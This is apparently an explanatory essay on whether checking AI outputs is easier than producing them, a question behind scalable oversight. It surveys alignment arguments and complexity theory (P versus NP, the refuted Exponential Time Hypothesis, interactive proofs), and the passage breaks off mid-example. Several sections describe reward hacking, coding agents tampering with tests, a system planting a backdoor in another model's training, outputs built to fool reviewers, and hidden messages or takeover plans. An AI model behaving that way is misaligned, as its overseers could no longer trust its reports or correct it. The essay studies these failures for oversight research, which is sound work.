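# Is Checking Easier Than Producing? Judging Objectives for Superhuman AI Systems

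## The claim and the work it is meant to do

The claim is that checking whether a plan, proof, design or other output meets a requirement (verification) is easier than producing one that does (generation). A hard sudoku, for example, can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. The claim matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, because several proposals for supervising systems more capable than their makers depend on it. If checking is easier, people may be able to oversee work that they could not do themselves.

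Such a system works towards an objective, which is a score or instruction that its makers build or train it to satisfy. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the system tries out different behaviours, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the behaviours that received higher rewards. The reward is only a proxy for what the makers want. Where the two differ, the system may find an exploit, meaning an outcome that scores well but that the makers did not want.

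Suppose a city wants shorter journeys and asks an AI system for traffic plans. It scores each plan by the average speed of all cars, because speed is easy to record. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a small version of this problem, a simulated highway with an on-ramp. A trained network drove the merging car, and a standard model of human driving drove the rest. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so its passengers never completed their journey. Average speed still rose, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered the stopped car and no longer had to brake for it. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a later study of the same kind of merge, the stopped car also blocks the cars behind it, and the average commute grows for as long as the simulation runs.

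The hope behind the claim is that we can judge a plan when we see it, even if we could not have thought of it ourselves. A traffic engineer might never think of raising speeds by parking a car on the ramp, but would need only a few seconds of watching a simulation of it to reject the idea.

Banning every plan that nobody foresaw would be a poor substitute, because some of those plans are the reason for building the system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two kinds of surprise. One is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The other is a system that scores points through a bug in its simulator. Somebody has to tell the two apart, and until a strong planner exists, the city can practise only on plans that its own engineers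 or weaker software can produce.

The claim also supports a way of setting objectives without writing them down. In training on human approval, people rate or compare a system's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, from an online collection of alignment writing, explains the idea in terms that go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. The raters need not know how to do the task. But any mistake they make regularly becomes part of the objective, and training rewards the system for exploiting it just as it would for exploiting a badly written score.

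### Where the claim comes from

In 2018, Leike and colleagues assumed that for many tasks we want to solve, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. Their programme depended on this assumption. By "easier" they meant that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights, though they also allowed a complexity theorist's reading of the word. They did not claim that the assumption always holds.

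Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, put it more strongly in 2022, writing that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every domain of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he named computer science papers, physics theories, graphics chips and software. He attached conditions to some of these. For example, he said judging software is easier than writing it if the judge can use the program, get clear explanations of what the programmer did and why, and ask for good tests.

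Christiano was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that people could not verify the plans that matter most if a much more capable system proposed them. One commenter gave a reason for such doubts in the 2022 discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposes having AI systems do alignment research. The commenter argued that a search for work that looks promising to a reviewer also selects for work that fools the reviewer.

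Jan Leike made the fullest early case for the claim in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to produce alignment research while people focused on evaluating it, so he needed the claim to hold for research. He argued for this with examples from five domains.

The first example is formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that many problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly (the conjecture that P differs from NP). In sports and games, a match is worth watching only if the crowd can tell who is winning, and a competition makes sense only if playing well is much harder than telling who is winning. Among consumer products, almost anyone can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. For jobs, the argument is economic, because a company can devote only a fraction of an employee's working time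 to judging that employee's work. If such brief judgement carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped evaluation ought to outcompete those that did it.

For research, the fifth domain, Leike cited figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A NeurIPS paper takes perhaps a thousand hours or more to write and about twelve hours to review, yet when the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77 per cent of the time. That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them, and committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike claims only that the result holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

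In most of these cases the judge sees the result. The crowd has a scoreboard, and the buyer has the phone in hand. Leike's essay gives nutritional supplements as an exception. They often lack the benefits or even the ingredients on the label, and buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out, so poor products flood the market. I think a traffic plan that a city has to approve before trying is harder to judge than the phone but easier than the supplement.

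The essay also names tasks for which the claim fails. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog takes a moment, but deciding whether a block of scrambled data hides such a picture may be hopeless. When Leike (2023) repeated these examples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that cryptography also includes tasks where checking is easier than producing, since anyone can verify a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

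Researchers now apply the claim to AI systems themselves, with mixed results. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that language models often verify outputs more reliably than they generate them, and credits this gap with many recent advances in self-improvement and reasoning. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, concludes the opposite for programs that write software, where producing a sophisticated candidate solution has become easier than checking it reliably. The two findings are compatible because a factual question usually has a settled answer, whereas software has to do what its user had in mind, and tests capture only some of that.

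### What "easier" leaves open

Checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard to be useful to a supervisor. If a plan took a thousand years of human thought to produce and ten years to check, checking would be a hundred times easier but too slow for a city that must decide this spring. Leike makes a related point about training on human approval. As AI improves, it takes on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably judge does not rise with it. He expects the method to start failing when the tasks become too hard for people to judge reliably, and proposes giving the judges AI assistants.

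His example is a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code. If a second model points to a line and names an input on which that line goes wrong, a person can confirm the bug with much less work than it would have taken to find it. Three tasks are in play here:

- finding a flaw;
- recognising a flaw once someone has shown it;
- confirming that no flaw exists.

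A person can confirm a reported bug with one input that triggers it, but confirming that there are no bugs means ruling out failure on every input. Someone who has checked ten reported bugs may know nothing about an eleventh that the assistant missed. If the assistant were perfect at finding bugs, a report of no further bugs would be good evidence that none remained. But as Leike acknowledges, it is hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work people cannot evaluate directly.

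The difficulty of checking an output also depends on whether it is honest or adversarial. An honest output may contain mistakes, but nobody has arranged them to escape notice. An adversarial output has been selected, by intent or by training, to pass the check whether or not it is good. Leike concedes in his essay that adversarial outputs may be a lot harder to evaluate. In his hypothetical example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would read the training code and find nothing wrong.

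Selecting for proposals that look good can produce wrong ones even without malice. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that, among texts of a certain length, 2^200 look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would find a correct one with probability 2^100/2^200 = 2^−100, or about one in 10^30, and selecting harder for promise would not help. Another participant objected that the same reasoning would imply that human researchers' persuasive work is almost always wrong, which it is not. The odds depend on how the author searches and how long the reviewer looks. Fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but this participant expected that to reverse in a long review helped by well-informed critics.

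The difference in origin also weakens one of Leike's arguments. He reasons that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and human research would be stuck too. But a human's proposal is unlikely to have been selected for looking safe while being unsafe. A reviewer cannot assume the same about the output of a system trained to win the reviewer's approval. *Can we safely automate alignment research* therefore discusses the problems of evaluating AI systems that are not working against people before it turns to systems that are.

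Finally, a judge may see an output alone or an output with an explanation. A bare "yes" to a hard question is as difficult to check as the question is to answer, so Leike and colleagues treat yes-or-no questions as an exception to their assumption. They argue that it holds again once the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's ideas, describes a stricter version in which developers train the system to answer questions about its actions in as much detail as anyone wants, thoroughly audit randomly chosen answers, and punish any that seem subversive. Explanations give a judge more to examine, but they also give the system a second output to optimise for approval, so they help only if false explanations are harder to make convincing than true ones.

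### Approving a plan and testing an objective

The claim has two uses, and easy checking does much more for one than for the other.

In the first case, the strong planner already exists and hands the city a plan, which officials study before they change any traffic lights. The officials only have to judge the plan, but they must do so without seeing its results. Leike asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, which would be a sensible precaution if the code might contain an attack on the machine it runs on. He answers that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The city could run the plan in a simulator, but then it would depend on the simulator. When Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in a video game for keeping a plane alive without shooting, some agents found a bug that held the plane still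 at the start of the level while the game kept running.

In the second use, the city has no strong planner yet and wants to know whether its score would be safe to give to one. To find out, someone has to come up with the troubling plan. The engineer would reject the parked car at a glance, but only after someone proposes it, and the weaker planners available for testing may never do so.

The traffic experiment shows how this can happen. Pan and colleagues tried nine deliberately faulty scores in four simulated settings: traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game. Five of the nine led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those five the change came abruptly as the networks grew. A designer who tested only networks below the threshold would have seen nothing wrong. Checking the score's correlation with the true objective would often not have helped either,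 because in most settings the two stayed positively correlated even while the trained networks were exploiting the difference. The on-ramp scored by average speed was the exception. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared a suspect network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. On a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent, every detector scored below 60 on at least one of five tasks. These were small simulations, and four of the faulty scores did no harm, so the results show that such thresholds exist, but not how common they are.

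People can also search for exploits, but they face the same difficulty that made the claim appealing to them. According to *The Verification Horizon*, people who want a piece of software often cannot state everything they expect of it until a counterexample shows them what they left out, and such counterexamples are hard to predict or list.

One response is to keep correcting the objective during training rather than settle it in advance. Leike and colleagues have the user keep giving feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model learns from the counterexamples the improving agent produces. The Qwen developers did something similar for coding. They reviewed logs of their agents' work, found shortcuts such as looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests, and built a monitor for that behaviour. Together with a filter for badly specified tasks, the monitor cut the share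 of problems that agents solved by such shortcuts from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent across three versions of a benchmark of real software repairs. This method replaces the second use of the claim with a long series of the first. It works only if the judge recognises each new exploit when it appears and the first appearance does no damage that the city cannot undo.

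## What P, NP and co-NP say about checking and finding

Leike's first example of checking being easier than producing was the conjecture that P differs from NP. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

### One puzzle and three tasks

Take three switches, each on or off, and four rules:

1. Switch 1 is on or switch 2 is on.
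2. Switch 2 is on or switch 3 is on.
3. Switch 2 is off.
4. Switch 1 is off or switch 3 is off.

The satisfiability problem asks whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule on a list. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains it using only the first two rules. Five of the eight settings obey both: the four with switch 2 on, and on-off-on. Of these, only on-off-on also obeys rule 3.

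Checking that setting against the first three rules takes one pass down the list, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the list's length. But the obvious way to find the setting is to try all eight, and every extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings, and a computer that tried a billion a second could need 40 trillion years.

With rule 4 added, no setting works. To confirm that by brute force, we have to name a broken rule for each of the eight settings.

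| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | A rule this setting breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 1 |
| off | off | on | 1 |
| off | on | off | 3 |
| off | on | on | 3 |
| on | off | off | 2 |
| on | off | on | 4 |
| on | on | off | 3 |
| on | on | on | 3 |

For 100 switches the table would have about 10^30 rows. This puzzle has a shortcut. Rule 3 turns switch 2 off, so rules 1 and 2 force switches 1 and 3 on, which rule 4 forbids. Nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable list of rules has a comparably short proof that no setting satisfies it.

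Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can answer. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have certificates, which are short pieces of extra information that let a fast method confirm the answer. When the answer is "no", nothing offered as a certificate may pass the check. Satisfiability is in NP because a setting that breaks no rule is a certificate. The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates. "Do all settings break a rule?" is in co-NP because one setting that breaks no rule proves that the answer is "no". P lies inside both classes, since a fast method can answer its problems without a certificate.

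These are yes-or-no problems, whereas a supervisor usually wants a plan. For satisfiability the difference hardly matters, because anyone with a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question could find a good setting by asking it once per switch. With the first three rules, the first question is whether there is a good setting with switch 1 on. There is, so the second question is whether there is one with switches 1 and 2 both on. There isn't, so switch 2 must be off. The third question is whether having 1 on, 2 off and 3 on is a good setting, and it is.

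*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives a larger example. An employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does at once, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300. This task is NP-complete, as are satisfiability and tens of thousands of other problems. Researchers have shown how to translate each of these problems into the others, so a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them.

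### What P ≠ NP would establish

If P differs from NP, no fast method solves satisfiability, or any other NP-complete problem, on every input. Many problems would then have solutions that are quick to check but not always quick to find.

That is a statement about some problems, and it doesn't imply that most problems are like this. Finding the shortest route between two points on a map is also in NP when phrased as a yes-or-no question, and it can be solved quickly. Many other problems are not in NP at all. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, points out that NP contains, by definition, only problems with easily checked solutions, so people who take their intuition from it have selected for easy checking before they start comparing. He concludes that P ≠ NP implies only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. Even that is slightly too strong, because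 NP includes P, the problems that can be solved quickly.

The conjecture also concerns the worst case and very large inputs. A method could fail on a few contrived formulas and still work on every formula an engineer meets. A running time that grows as the hundredth power of the input's length counts as fast but would be useless, so finding might still be much harder than checking in practice even if someone proved that P equals NP. The conjecture doesn't settle whether designing a city's traffic plans resembles the switch puzzle.

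Mathematicians have proved very little about the size of the gap between checking and finding. According to *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026), nobody has even shown that a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory needs more than a constant multiple of the time it takes to read the input to solve satisfiability. A 1983 result does separate checking from finding on one simple model of a computer. It shows that there is a problem whose solutions a machine can check in time proportional to the input's length, but which no machine can solve that quickly. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) call this result modest in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*.

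P versus NP remains open. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open mathematical problems in October 2026, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) judged that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being solved. On 3 December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Computational Complexity called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

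### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many computer scientists have worked with a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with at most three switches in each rule. The hypothesis states that for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs with n switches. If c were 0.1, for example, this minimum would double with every ten extra switches.

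The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a proof on 26 October 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, for n switches and m rules of any fixed maximum length, as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

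The O stands for a constant that the formula leaves out. The first factor is a fixed power of the input's size. The exponent in the second factor used to be a fixed fraction of n. It is now n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. So as the puzzle grows, it takes more and more extra switches to double the running time. The algorithm also counts the good settings, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

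Dias and Lima use rules 1 and 2 above to explain one of OpenAI's two methods. Each rule scores 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each setting and adding the results over all eight settings gives 5, the number of good settings. If the two rules had no switch in common, we could count the settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts. This saves a lot of work in large puzzles, since two separate groups of 50 switches take 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. It doesn't work here because both rules involve switch 2.

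The method gets around this by changing the puzzle gradually. In rule 2 only, it replaces switch 2 with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, where on counts as 1 and off as 0. The total then becomes 5 − 2T, a straight line with slope −2. At T = 1, rule 2 involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Following the line back to T = 0 raises the total from 3 to 5, the answer to the original puzzle. In large puzzles the line becomes a curve, and the hard part is computing enough points and slopes on it in less time than trying every setting would take. The running time above comes from a different method in an appendix of OpenAI's paper.

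None of this helps anybody solve a real puzzle. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the method in the appendix is an exhaustive search until the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the technical names for switches and rules). The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm for counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables. This lowered the size at which its proved running time beats the best older methods from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. Majdoddin also proved that, under a simplified cost model, a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's cannot gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants alone will not make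 it practical.

The proofs have become simpler faster than the algorithms have become usable. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, at some loss of speed. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof in November.

The speed-up also applies to only part of NP. Strassle and Subercaseaux extended it to any computation that guesses a solution and checks it in t steps, and showed that an ordinary computation can replace the guessing, in time 2^O(t/√(log t)). But the gain depends on how long the check takes. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, writing down a tour takes about n log n bits. With t at least that large, the new bound is worse than the roughly 2^n time that the best existing method needs. In another example, from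 *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), choosing the fewest points in a network that touch every link becomes faster in theory, but no speed-up is known for several related problems in which the chosen points must also form a connected group.

So the theoretical gap between finding and checking is narrower than most experts believed, but it is still very wide. Checking a setting takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula, while the new method of finding one takes longer than any fixed power of that length. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, that no method solves satisfiability on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this assumption, and Brunner and colleagues show that it preserves many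 of the results that depended on the refuted hypothesis, with only slightly smaller exponents.

People believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis largely because nobody had found a faster algorithm, and then AI systems found one. Failure to find an algorithm is therefore weaker evidence that none exists. Belief in P ≠ NP rests partly on the same kind of evidence, though refuting it would take a far larger speed-up.

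### Programs that halt

Wentworth offers the halting of computer programs as a case where generation is easier than verification. Writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, since one that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano replied that anyone can set up such a contrast by picking borderline cases. It is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, because you can make it twelve inches tall. If someone brings you a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you would need precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to judge it, or you could ask them to make it taller. Likewise, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you can send it back.

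This works when some good answers are easy to check and the producer can supply one. For example, many websites do not let users post HTML, the language of web pages, because harmless HTML is easy to write but hard to tell from harmful HTML. They instead accept a simpler format in which harm is easier to rule out. However, the judge also rejects good answers that are hard to check, so a city that wants plans its engineers could never have thought of may lose some of the best ones. Wentworth replied to Christiano that checking becomes hard when an adversary chooses the input, because the check must then work on everything the adversary might send. An adversary would send a program that appears certain to halt but does not. They also disagree about whether such a trick could still work after someone pointed it out.

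Another reply is that Wentworth's generator never had to justify its answer. In complexity theory, verifying means checking an answer together with a certificate. Whoever writes a halting program can add a certificate, such as the number of steps after which it stops, and the judge can run the program for that long. If the number is too large to be practical, the judge can reject the program. This reply works only for programs that halt. A program that runs forever has no last step to report, and no proof system covers every such program.

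A third reply depends on the difference between a problem and a proof system. In a fixed proof system, generating a proof can be easier than checking it. But a problem belongs to NP if at least one valid proof system makes its "yes" answers quick to check, and when we can choose the system, checking cannot be harder than generating. Suppose a method G finds a proof whenever there is one and reports failure otherwise. Then we can define a new system in which every proof is blank and the judge runs G, so checking is exactly as hard as generating a proof with G. The interesting conjecture is that some problems have a proof system that makes checking fast, but no fast method can find their proofs in any system.

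This argument is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a supervisor much, because the judge in it runs the generator and trusts the result. If the generator is a powerful AI system, the supervisor wants to check whether it can be trusted.

### Easy to make, hard to check

The halting example depends on a problem that no computer can solve, but producing can also be easier than checking in more ordinary problems. Multiplying the primes 53 and 61 gives 3233 and requires no factoring. Someone who receives only 3233 and has to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes must in effect factor it. That is easy for four digits, but there is no known fast method for ordinary computers that works on numbers of any size.

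Cryptographic hash functions provide another case. They scramble an input in a way that is easy to compute and believed to be hard to reverse. Producing the hash of a large prime is easy, but someone who sees only the hash would need an infeasibly long search to tell whether it came from a prime.

Both difficulties disappear if the maker hands over the primes. The judge can test whether they are prime, then multiply or hash them and compare the result with the output. So these problems are in NP, and a supervisor who can demand a certificate can check the answers. A judge who sees only the output may be unable to check it, which gives a system something to gain by withholding the certificate. In Leike's example of an encrypted picture of a dog, the judge could settle the question at once with the secret key.

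The two examples differ when the answer is "no". We can show that a number is not the product of exactly two primes by giving its complete list of prime factors. There is no obvious certificate that a string is not the hash of any prime below some limit, which leaves us trying every such prime.

### Refrigerators

Wentworth has also argued that most real-world problems are outside NP. Suppose he wants to buy the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. To put this problem in NP, someone would have to write a fast test that passes exactly when a given refrigerator is the best choice. Wentworth would not know how to write one even with a perfect simulation of himself, because his long-term values differ from both what he says he values and what his choices reveal. A proof from an AI system would not help either, because it would have to start from assumptions about what he values,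 and he could not tell which assumptions were right.

One reply was that this confuses two meanings of "problem". In complexity theory, a problem is an exact mathematical question, such as how many settings satisfy a list of rules. Researchers generally believe that this counting problem is outside NP, but you can still solve it slowly by trying every setting and keeping a tally. Nobody can describe even a slow method for finding the refrigerator that best fits your values, so that task is neither inside nor outside NP. If we could write a formula that quickly scored each refrigerator by your values, the problem would be in P, since a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the highest.

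The reply is right about the terminology, and I think it strengthens Wentworth's practical point. When a problem is hard to compute, faster computers or a helpful certificate may make judging feasible, but neither supplies a missing definition of what the judge wants. Wentworth gives a similar example from software. Tools can prove that a large piece of code from a contractor meets a formal specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code, or more.

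Sometimes the judge lacks information instead. In another of his examples, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector still cannot tell whether that part was good, because finding the faulty part would be a large project of its own. Everybody agrees on what a good part is, but the judge cannot tell who made one, even after seeing the final result.

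### When is an objective safe?

Where somebody has written down what counts as acceptable, complexity theory can say something exact about objectives. Let s(x) be the score of an option x. An objective is safe at a threshold t if every option that scores at least t is acceptable:

for all x, if s(x) ≥ t then x is acceptable.

A single unacceptable option that scores at least t shows that the objective is unsafe. If options have short descriptions, and their scores and acceptability are quick to compute, then such an option is a certificate that can be checked quickly. So "Is this objective unsafe?" is in NP, and "Is this objective safe?" is in co-NP.

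A safe objective may have no certificate. The switch puzzle can be turned into an example in which each plan sets the three switches and either parks a car on the ramp or leaves it clear. Plans that park the car are unacceptable, and all others are fine. The objective gives full marks to any plan that leaves the ramp clear, but it gives them to a plan that parks the car only if the switches obey every rule. Under the first three rules, the objective is unsafe at full marks, and on-off-on with a parked car proves it. Under all four rules, it is safe only because no setting obeys them all.

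We could replace these rules with any other list, so a general way of certifying safe objectives would also certify when a list of rules has no good setting. Most theorists believe that NP differs from co-NP, which is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. If they are right, some safe objectives have no quickly checkable proof of safety in any proof system. Like P ≠ NP, this concerns the worst case. Designers can choose an objective that comes with a short safety argument, as the four-rule puzzle does.

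Random testing cannot rule out an unacceptable option. If 3,000 randomly chosen options include no unacceptable one, the designers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one option in a thousand is unacceptable. But a strong planner looks for the highest score instead of choosing at random. If one option in 2^100 is unacceptable and has the highest score, testers will almost certainly miss it, and the planner may choose it.

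The same assumptions make it easy to approve a plan, because the city can test whatever plan it receives for acceptability or build the test into the score. The difficulty of proving an objective safe matters most when acceptability depends on human judgement, which is too slow to apply to every option and may be as poorly defined as "the best refrigerator".

### Moves and countermoves

So far, checking an option once has been enough to decide whether it is acceptable. But many plans are acceptable only if they still work after other people respond to them. For example, when a city changes its traffic lights, drivers find new routes, a neighbouring town adjusts its own lights, and the city responds.

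The switches can show how this affects checking. Suppose a planner who wants every rule obeyed sets switch 1, then an opponent sets switch 2, then the planner sets switch 3. With only rules 1 and 2, the planner can always win by turning switches 1 and 3 on, whatever the opponent does. If rule 3 is added, the opponent wins by turning switch 2 on. The setting on-off-on still obeys all three rules, but the planner cannot force the opponent to leave switch 2 off.

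A single good setting therefore doesn't prove that the planner can win. In general, a proof has to include an answer to every move the opponent might make. If the two sides take turns setting 100 switches, the opponent makes 50 choices, so there are about 10^15 possible sequences of replies. Some games have a simple winning rule, such as "turn switch 3 on", but there is no known way to give a short, quickly checkable proof for every game the planner can win.

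A computer can decide such a game without much memory, though it may take a long time. It plays through one sequence of moves, notes who won, and reuses the same memory for the next. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited by a fixed power of the input's length, and it contains both NP and co-NP. Games like this one with an unlimited number of turns are among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

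One reader of Wentworth's argument applied these classes to an AI system's plans. Checking that a plan contains no hidden message is closer to co-NP, because the judge must rule out every way of hiding one. Checking that a series of actions is not the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be closer to PSPACE, because the answer depends on all the moves that could follow. A judge working alone would have to explore those moves, but interactive proofs and debate let the judge question the stronger party or hear an opponent's objections.

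## How interactive proofs and debate let a weak judge check more

A judge who reads a certificate receives one message and cannot reply. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined in 1985, the judge asks a prover a series of questions. The prover may be far more powerful than the judge and may lie.

Questioning a prover lets a judge check more only if the judge chooses the questions at random. The textbook draft *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) shows that a judge who chooses questions by a fixed rule can check only problems in NP, because a prover who knows the rule can work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as a certificate. In the book's example of random questioning, Marla claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur pours one into each of two unmarked cups, choosing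 at random which goes where, and asks her to name them. After she answers correctly in 50 such trials, he has good reason to believe her, even if he cannot taste the difference himself.

### Telling two networks apart

The same kind of test works on a mathematical problem. Two road networks, each a list of numbered junctions and the roads between them, have the same layout (mathematicians call them isomorphic graphs) if renumbering the junctions of one turns it into the other. That renumbering is a certificate that the layouts match. The obvious way to show that two layouts differ is to try every renumbering, and 20 junctions have about 2.4 × 10^18. When Arora and Barak wrote, nobody knew of a short certificate that would work for every pair of networks with different layouts.

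Let network A be the street 1–2–3–4, and let network B be a star in which junction 1 has a road to each of 2, 3 and 4. A prover claims that the layouts differ. The judge tests the claim as follows:

1. The judge tosses a coin in secret to pick A or B.
2. The judge renumbers the junctions of that network at random and sends the prover only the result. Suppose the coin picks A and the result has the roads 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4.
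3. The prover names the network it came from. No junction in the result has three roads, so the prover answers A.
4. The judge accepts the answer if it matches the coin.

An honest prover passes every round. Suppose instead that B is the street 2–4–1–3, which has the same layout as A, so the claim is false. A shuffled copy of A then looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, and no amount of computation can recover the coin toss from it. The prover can only guess, so it passes each round with probability 1/2. The chance of passing 20 rounds is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

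A street and a star are easy to tell apart by eye, but two networks with hundreds of junctions may not be. The judge still only has to shuffle one of them and compare two answers to become confident that no renumbering makes them match.

In this version a prover who saw the coin would always answer correctly. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser found a method that doesn't depend on secrecy. It uses the list of all numbered networks that have the layout of A or of B. Apart from a correction for symmetrical networks, this list is twice as long if the layouts differ as it is if they match. The judge openly announces a random target number and a random rule that turns each network into a number, then asks for a network on the list that the rule turns into the target. The prover can find one more often when the list is longer, and proves that the network is on the list by showing how to renumber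 A or B to get it. The judge's questions still have to be unpredictable, but the judge doesn't have to hide anything from the prover.

### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, some prover can make the judge accept it with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can make the judge accept it with probability above 1/3.

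The exact fractions do not matter, because the judge can repeat the test to make errors as rare as desired. One round of the network test is not sound by this definition, since a liar passes half the time, but two rounds are. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs with a fast judge. Arora and Barak point out that the judge must risk accepting some false claims in order to check problems outside NP.

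Soundness holds against every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power. A lying prover fails the network test, however intelligent it is, because the shuffled network contains no information about the coin. This guarantee is the strongest formal support for the idea that people could check the work of systems far more capable than themselves.

Completeness, by contrast, depends on the prover's ability. If a proof fails, the claim may be false, or the prover may have been unable or unwilling to prove it.

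### Catching a false count

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for the number of settings that obey a list of rules. Two rules from the switch puzzle illustrate their method, the sum-check protocol: switch 1 or switch 2 is on, and switch 2 is off. Of the four possible settings, only the one with switch 1 on and switch 2 off obeys both rules. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that no setting obeys both.

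The first step is to turn the rules into arithmetic. Write x for switch 1 and y for switch 2, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The formula

f(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y)

equals 1 for a setting that obeys both rules and 0 for any other. The prover is therefore claiming that the four values of f add up to 0, when they really add up to 1. The formula also accepts numbers that no switch can have, such as x = 4, and the judge uses these to expose the lie. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that numbers differing by 101 count as equal, so the judge has 101 numbers to choose from.

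In round 1, the judge asks for a formula for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The correct formula is x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would contradict the claimed total of 0. So the prover sends a false formula whose values there add up to 0, such as 1 − 2x. The judge then picks a random value for x, say 4. The false formula gives −7, while the true sum f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) is 4.

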